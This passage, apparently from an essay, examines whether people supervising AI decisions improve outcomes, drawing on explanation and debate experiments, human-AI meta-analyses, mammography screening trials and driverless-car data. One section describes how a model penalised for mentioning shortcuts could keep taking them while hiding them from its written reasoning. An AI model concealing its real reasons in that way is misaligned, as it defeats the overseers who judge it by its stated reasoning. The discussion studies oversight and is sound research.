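Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think the effort of checking explains much of this. If checking a reason takes as long as doing the task, people will often skip the check. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but on harder ones they led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Explanations helped more when they were easier to check, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money.

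A simplified version of this account is that a person checks when

$$e\,B > C$$

where *B* is the benefit of catching an error and *C* is the effort of checking. In life-critical work *B* is very large, which should encourage checking. But *e* is small, and each time engineers halve it, checking has to become twice as easy to remain equally worthwhile. A reason that takes a radiologist two seconds to verify, such as a box around the suspected bleed, may survive this better than a paragraph. The box won't help with a bleed that the software missed, because there would be nothing to draw it around.

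### When people see two machines disagree

Reingold and colleagues' trial of dissenting explanations resembles arguing machines with a person in the loop. Each of the 178 participants judged 20 hotel reviews on which two models disagreed, and the main model was wrong about eight of them. People who saw both models' reasons followed the main model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only one model's reasons.

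In a control condition, participants saw words for and against the prediction that all came from the main model. They followed its errors significantly more often than participants who saw a second model disagree. People seem to respond more to a disagreement between two systems than to a list of pros and cons from one.

But the dissent did not make them more accurate. People who judged the reviews without AI were right 61% of the time, and none of the AI conditions differed significantly from that. Those who saw the dissent agreed with the main model about as often as people who never saw its predictions. One participant wrote that they consulted the AI briefly and then went with their own judgement.

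Reingold's group argue that if people had merely become more suspicious, their accuracy would have dropped, because the main model was right more often than wrong. But the drop would have been small and could easily have gone undetected in a trial with about 45 people per condition. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions 15 percentage points less often (an invented figure), their accuracy would have fallen by only three points.

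*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested how a second opinion affects people's use of AI advice. In the first experiment, 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of 20. Some also saw another person's opinion. This second opinion led people to accept less of the AI's wrong advice, but also to reject more of its right advice. They took longer to decide, and their accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results, whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

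In that experiment, with 15 right recommendations for every five wrong ones, accuracy stays level if *d* rises by 15 points and *w* by five. With the same changes in a hospital where 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the supervisor would catch three more errors but spoil 49 more correct decisions. The real number spoiled should be lower, because an accurate second system would seldom dispute a correct decision. But that number depends on *q*, the share of correct decisions that an alarm sends for review, so *q* matters as much as the share of errors the alarm finds.

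Lu's group also let people ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so the design is promising but not established. It also depends on supervisors knowing when they need help, and the clinicians who missed planted errors often didn't know they needed it.

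An AI devil's advocate would go further and argue against every decision. Bansal's group tried a mild form of this by showing people reasons for the AI's two most likely answers. One version did so only when the AI was unsure. People then had a reason to doubt the unsure AI and agreed with it less, but they still had to find the right answer and were no more accurate.

The COVID-19 experiment gives an idea of what a full devil's advocate might do. In 223 of the sessions with a single adviser, the adviser argued against the judge's first answer. When that answer was wrong, the objection led 75% of judges to correct it. When it was right, 51% abandoned it. At those rates, a devil's advocate helps only if people's first answers are wrong more than

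$$\frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.75} \approx 40\%$$

of the time. Few supervisors of life-critical decisions should be wrong that often. Hearing both sides was safer. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates ended with a judge giving up a correct answer, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. A devil's advocate should therefore face an opponent who can answer the objections.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

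Even a persuasive and relevant reason may not be what led the machine to its decision. As Dejl and colleagues warned, a language model's written reasoning can leave out factors that affected its answer. Training could make this worse. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would think it had improved.

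The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe could have the same effect by accident. If clinicians tend to reject recommendations whose reasons include an acknowledged guess, a system trained on their approval may learn to keep guessing without disclosing it.

Defenders of argument-based interfaces can reply that people can check an argument against the facts, whatever its origin. If the software writes that a patient takes a blood thinner, the clinician can look at the prescription, whether or not the software used that fact in its calculation. Similarly, in Khan's experiment the software marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and judges were to trust only those. Khan's group doubt that debate would work without such evidence, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supported its answer.

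This reply is strong against false statements, but checking what the machine says does not reveal what it leaves out. In Michael's experiment, when judges questioned a single human adviser and reached the wrong verdict, 52% of the time the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get key evidence from them. An opponent can supply the missing evidence if it has access to the same records and does not share the first system's blind spot, but two models trained on similar data may well share it.

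The reply also covers only the decision at hand. Imagine software that recommends surgery and cites the size of the tumour, when it was responding to a label that one hospital's scanner prints on the image. The tumour may be large enough to justify surgery, so the clinician is right to agree. But the software could fail at a hospital with a different scanner, and nobody could tell that from its stated reasons. An engineer who wants to predict its next mistake needs to know what it actually responded to, even if a clinician can decide about one patient without knowing this.

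### What a trial with clinicians would need

These experiments used stories, mazes and film reviews, which are very different from life-critical decisions. Most participants were not experts in what they judged, their mistakes harmed nobody, and wrong advice was far more common than it would be at work. Participants also had an amount of time that only slower life-critical decisions, such as a tumour board's, allow. Khan's transcripts ran to as many as 900 words, or nearly four minutes of reading, and sessions in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 11 minutes.

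Some of these differences may favour arguments. Clinicians have information that the machine lacks, which should help them spot a bad reason, and they have more motive to check because the stakes are higher. If the software linked each claim to a scan, a test result or a passage in a guideline, those links could also serve the same purpose as the certified quotations in the debates.

Researchers could test this safely on past cases in which the correct decision is now known. They should use errors that a working program really made, not planted ones. Each clinician would work under a realistic time limit with one of five displays:

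1. the recommendation alone
2. the recommendation, with a warning when a second system disagrees
3. the warning and links to the relevant evidence, without arguments
4. the warning, the links and the program's own reasons
5. the warning, the links and reasons from both systems

Comparing the third display with the fifth would show how much of any benefit comes from the arguments and how much from finding the right page. Parrish's first experiment suggests that finding the page may matter more. The cases should include some where both systems make the same error, since the lack of a warning might make clinicians more confident in a wrong answer.

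The researchers would report *d*, *w* and the time taken for each display. Arguments would pass if they raised *d* and left *w* unchanged, but even a small rise in *w* could cancel the benefit, and small rises are hard to detect. The trial would need about 2,200 correct recommendations per display to distinguish a *w* of 5% from one of 7%, and more if clinicians differed widely. Detecting a rise in *d* from 50% to 65% would take only about 170 errors per display, as in the ward trial. A trial just large enough to show that arguments help clinicians catch errors could therefore be too small to detect the harm they do to correct decisions.

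## Does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

Supervisors catch some of a machine's errors but also make some of its correct decisions wrong, so the only way to know whether supervision is worth having is to compare the supervised machine with the same machine working unsupervised.

Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that a human and a machine together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues treat it as the most demanding standard for human oversight, harder to meet than taking over when a machine fails or spotting its errors, because it also requires people not to override the machine's good decisions.

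Many studies apply an easier test, whether people do better with the machine than without it. Suppose a clinician errs in 10% of cases, a program in 2%, and the two together in 4% (invented figures). Using the program would cut the clinician's errors by 60%, but the two together would make twice as many errors as the program alone. The easier test is still the right one where the law or the public won't let a machine decide by itself, because the alternative is then an unaided clinician.

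### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 results, which they put on a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

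so a *g* of −0.5 means that the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Hardly any of the studies were in the earlier set.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
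|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came from tasks at which the AI was better than people. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

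One of the experiments helps to explain why. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

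The odds calculation used for the heart-sound trial supports this. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI was right in 69% of the hotel reviews that only one of them judged correctly. To beat the AI, people had to choose the correct judgement in more than 69% of these reviews, but the published accuracies imply that they did so in only about 60%. For the birds, people had to choose correctly in more than 61% of such cases to improve on their own judgement, and they did so in about 86%.

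As machines improve, it quickly becomes harder for a person working with one to do better than the machine alone. If a clinician is right 90% of the time and a program 98%, the clinician must choose the right answer in more than 84% of the cases where only one of them is right. If the clinician is right 95% of the time and the program 99.9%, the figure is 98%.

The losses in the 2024 analysis are relative to the AI alone, and people gained more over their unaided performance when the AI was the stronger partner. A better machine can reduce the errors of the combination even as the combination falls further behind the machine alone. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes therefore doesn't follow from the analysis.

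The averages are also limited as evidence about supervision, because the 2024 analysis mostly covers people who review every case rather than people who are called to selected ones. In more than 95% of its systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

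Only 171 of the newer analysis's 1,955 results, or about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone, which is a more important weakness for this question. Most researchers still use the easier test of whether a person does better with AI than without it.

### Sorting mammograms

Breast-cancer screening is the best real-world test of sending selected cases to people. In much of Europe, two specialists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a discussion or a further reading (arbitration) settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Replacing one reader with AI produces something close to Fridman's design, except that one of the two systems is a person. A missed cancer can kill, though the decision takes days rather than seconds.

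MASAI, the largest randomised trial, assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. The radiologists' reading load fell by 44%.

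Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is interval cancers, those that appear between one screening and the next. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, which is 12% fewer, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with no more false alarms.

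MASAI's results are excellent, but they don't show whether a radiologist with AI does better than AI alone, which is a harder test. A radiologist read every scan, and no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 54,991 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. AI as the only reader found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. On those figures, adding one radiologist to the AI raised detection by about 6%. But even in the AI-only result, a panel of radiologists decided which of the flagged women to recall.

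That panel acted on AI flags less often than on radiologists' flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI. An AI flag was therefore about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though the panel acted on it a third as often. The panel may have distrusted the software, or the signs of cancer may have been harder for a person to see.

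### What arbitrators do with a correct AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined this step in detail. They took the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software, and had 22 specialists working in pairs arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules sent to them. Because the researchers knew what had happened to the women over the next 39 months, they could count cancers that nobody had found at the time. (This is why the shares of cancers below look low.)

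| | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers still flagged after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The reader and the AI together flagged 17% more cancers than two readers did, but arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. The loss was greatest for cancers that became known only later, where arbitrators kept about 31 of the roughly 124 that the reader or the AI had flagged.

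Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software's sensitivity was 61% at what appear to be the same two centres, which implies that the arbitrators rejected about a fifth of its correct flags.

The arbitrators often had good reason to send these women home. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there would have found nothing. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still sent the woman home. They also had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all the cases they arbitrated in this part of the study. A scan that looks much the same as one from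 three years earlier is reassuring, perhaps too much so when the cancer is small.

The same arbitrators spared roughly 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but they also dismissed about 117 cancers that the reader or the AI had flagged. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and whether people or software should decide, depends on how bad each mistake is. Across five screening services and 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues found that the software alone would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 and flagged 9.3 cancers, while the existing programme recalled 40 and caught 8.0. That is about 18 more needless recalls for each extra cancer flagged. The reader with AI performed almost the same as two readers, so the ratio is similar if the software replaces the reader with AI and the arbitrators. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall should prefer the software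 alone, although it sometimes marks the wrong place, so doctors might not find every cancer it flagged.

The saving in work is clearer. The number of human readings fell by half, or by 46% once Warren's group counted the scans that the software couldn't process. They estimate a 40% saving in time after allowing for the extra arbitrations.

### When the machine checks the person

The person can also decide first, with the machine raising the alarm. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied such a system at 12 German screening sites. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

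Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times, or about once in 117 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Fewer than two women were recalled needlessly for each cancer found. Some of the recalled women might have been recalled anyway because of the other reader.

The software also labelled 59% of the scans as normal, and radiologists could disagree. They recalled 1,905 of the women with such scans and found 20 cancers, which is 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. Having radiologists check the software therefore achieved far less than the reverse. This may be partly because they hurried. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled ones, and may have missed cancers that a slower reading would have found.

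Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and the groups may have differed even after Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this. Much of the increase was in cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, some of which would never have become dangerous. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the research.

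A more recent trial left the low-risk scans entirely to the software. All 31,301 women also had the usual double reading, so the researchers could compare the two approaches on the same scans. Radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. Recalls also rose by 15%, and the extra recalls came from the scans that radiologists still read. Radiologists could evidently stop reading most of the scans without reducing the number of cancers found.

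Outside screening, the best-known trial of this kind took place at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a red warning if it found a likely mistake. Korom and colleagues (2025), who included staff of OpenAI, the model's maker, studied 39,849 visits, some with the tool and some without. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. But patients did not clearly benefit, and about 4% in each group later reported not feeling better. Most people who visit such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so the trial would have needed many more patients, or sicker ones, to show an effect on health.

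This arrangement avoids some of the problems of supervising a machine. The clinician does the work, so they don't have to stay alert while watching a machine do it. Fatigue doesn't affect the alarm, and the clinician forms a judgement before seeing the machine's. Reversing the roles is harder in a car, because a driver who steers by hand for the whole journey gets little of the convenience they paid for.

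### Cars with nobody to supervise them

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a machine performs without a supervisor on board. Over 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, up to September 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the estimate for human drivers in the same cities. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

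Waymo supplied its own mileage and helped to choose the benchmarks, but American companies must report such crashes to the government, so outsiders can check the count. The human figures are less certain, because drivers don't report every minor crash. Serious injuries are more likely to be reported, though, and a gap of 91% is too wide for underreporting to explain. Deaths can't be usefully compared, because average American drivers would have had only one or two in that distance.

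People still help these cars remotely. When a Waymo car is uncertain how to proceed, such as at a blocked street, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a route. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the suggestion. Cruise, a former rival, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. Remote workers of this kind cannot brake for a pedestrian, and they hear only about problems that the software has detected. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, an error that the software had not reliably detected.

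Waymo's results do not show that a Tesla or a Ford would be safer without its driver. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company chooses where they operate. The comparison is also with human drivers, not with the same software supervised by a person.

An older Waymo study (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) made that second comparison, using 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained safety drivers on board. Each time a driver took over, the researchers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and another 29 that happened only in the simulations. By that estimate, the safety drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%.

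This is strong evidence that supervision can work, but it comes from paid professionals whom the company trained and monitored. Ordinary owners were unlikely to do as well. Waymo could still have been right to remove the professionals later, because better software leaves even a good supervisor few crashes to prevent.

### When a supervisor is worth having

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is the information available to the person. Someone judging hotel reviews has only the text that the software has already analysed, whereas someone identifying a bird in a photograph can draw on a lifetime of looking at birds. The London arbitrators had earlier mammograms as an extra comparison, but these did not settle whether a faint mark was cancer. An ultrasound or a biopsy can settle that, so a supervisor who can order further tests doesn't need to be a better judge than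 the machine.

The supervisor must also be able to recognise the error when they look at it. Phoenix's safety drivers could see a car pulling out in front of them, but the arbitrators were looking for cancers so faint that other specialists had already missed most of them. When errors are that hard to see, reviewing more carefully may simply lead people to reject more of the machine's correct warnings.

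The time a person has to respond matters here, as it does for reading arguments. A disputed mammogram can wait for a panel to review it, and a driverless car can stop in front of a blocked street while a remote worker decides what to do. But the Phoenix drivers had to be watching the road already to respond in time.

The last condition, a good choice of cases, can fail after a system has passed its tests. When Kelly and colleagues ran the software on new scans at two London services, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold on scans from 2016, and by 2023 both the equipment and the women being screened had changed. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been in use, the arbitrators would have spent those weeks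 rejecting false alarms and might well have learned to reject correct ones as well.

### What would settle it in a given sector

Most trials lack a group in which the machine decides alone. In cancer screening, researchers could estimate how the machine would do alone while people still read every woman's scan. They would record the software's result for each scan before anyone read it, screen as usual, and follow every woman until her next screening. Cancers found later would show which of the overruled flags had been right. To find missed cancers sooner, doctors could offer further imaging to a random sample of women whom the AI had flagged and people had cleared.

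England has just begun a trial, EDITH, that could do this. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it is recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million over three years. The trial's size matters because interval cancers are rare. About 2.9 women per 1,000 developed one in the five British services that Kelly's group studied. A trial would need about 350,000 women in each of two groups to detect a 12% reduction, the difference seen in MASAI. EDITH would barely reach that size if every invited woman took part and the groups were equal.

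Carmakers could repeat the Phoenix method with ordinary owners. An independent laboratory would simulate what the car would have done after each takeover, and also count the crashes that takeovers caused. It could then compare total crashes with and without the supervisor. The simulation is the weak point, because other drivers might have reacted differently than it assumes. The laboratory could test the simulation on cases where nobody took over and the outcome is known.

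This comparison is hardest for armies, because no one can follow up the people a weapon has killed to learn whether it identified them correctly. Armies would have to replay recorded sensor data from exercises in which the true targets are known, with and without an officer supervising the machine, and include many civilians who look like targets.

In every sector, someone should decide how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the others before seeing the results. Otherwise a hospital that wanted to keep its arbitrators could point to the needless recalls they prevented, and a company selling software could point to the cancers the arbitrators dismissed. The results also apply only to the machine that researchers tested. A supervisor who improved on the decisions of last year's software may be making this year's decisions worse, so a large update calls for a new comparison.
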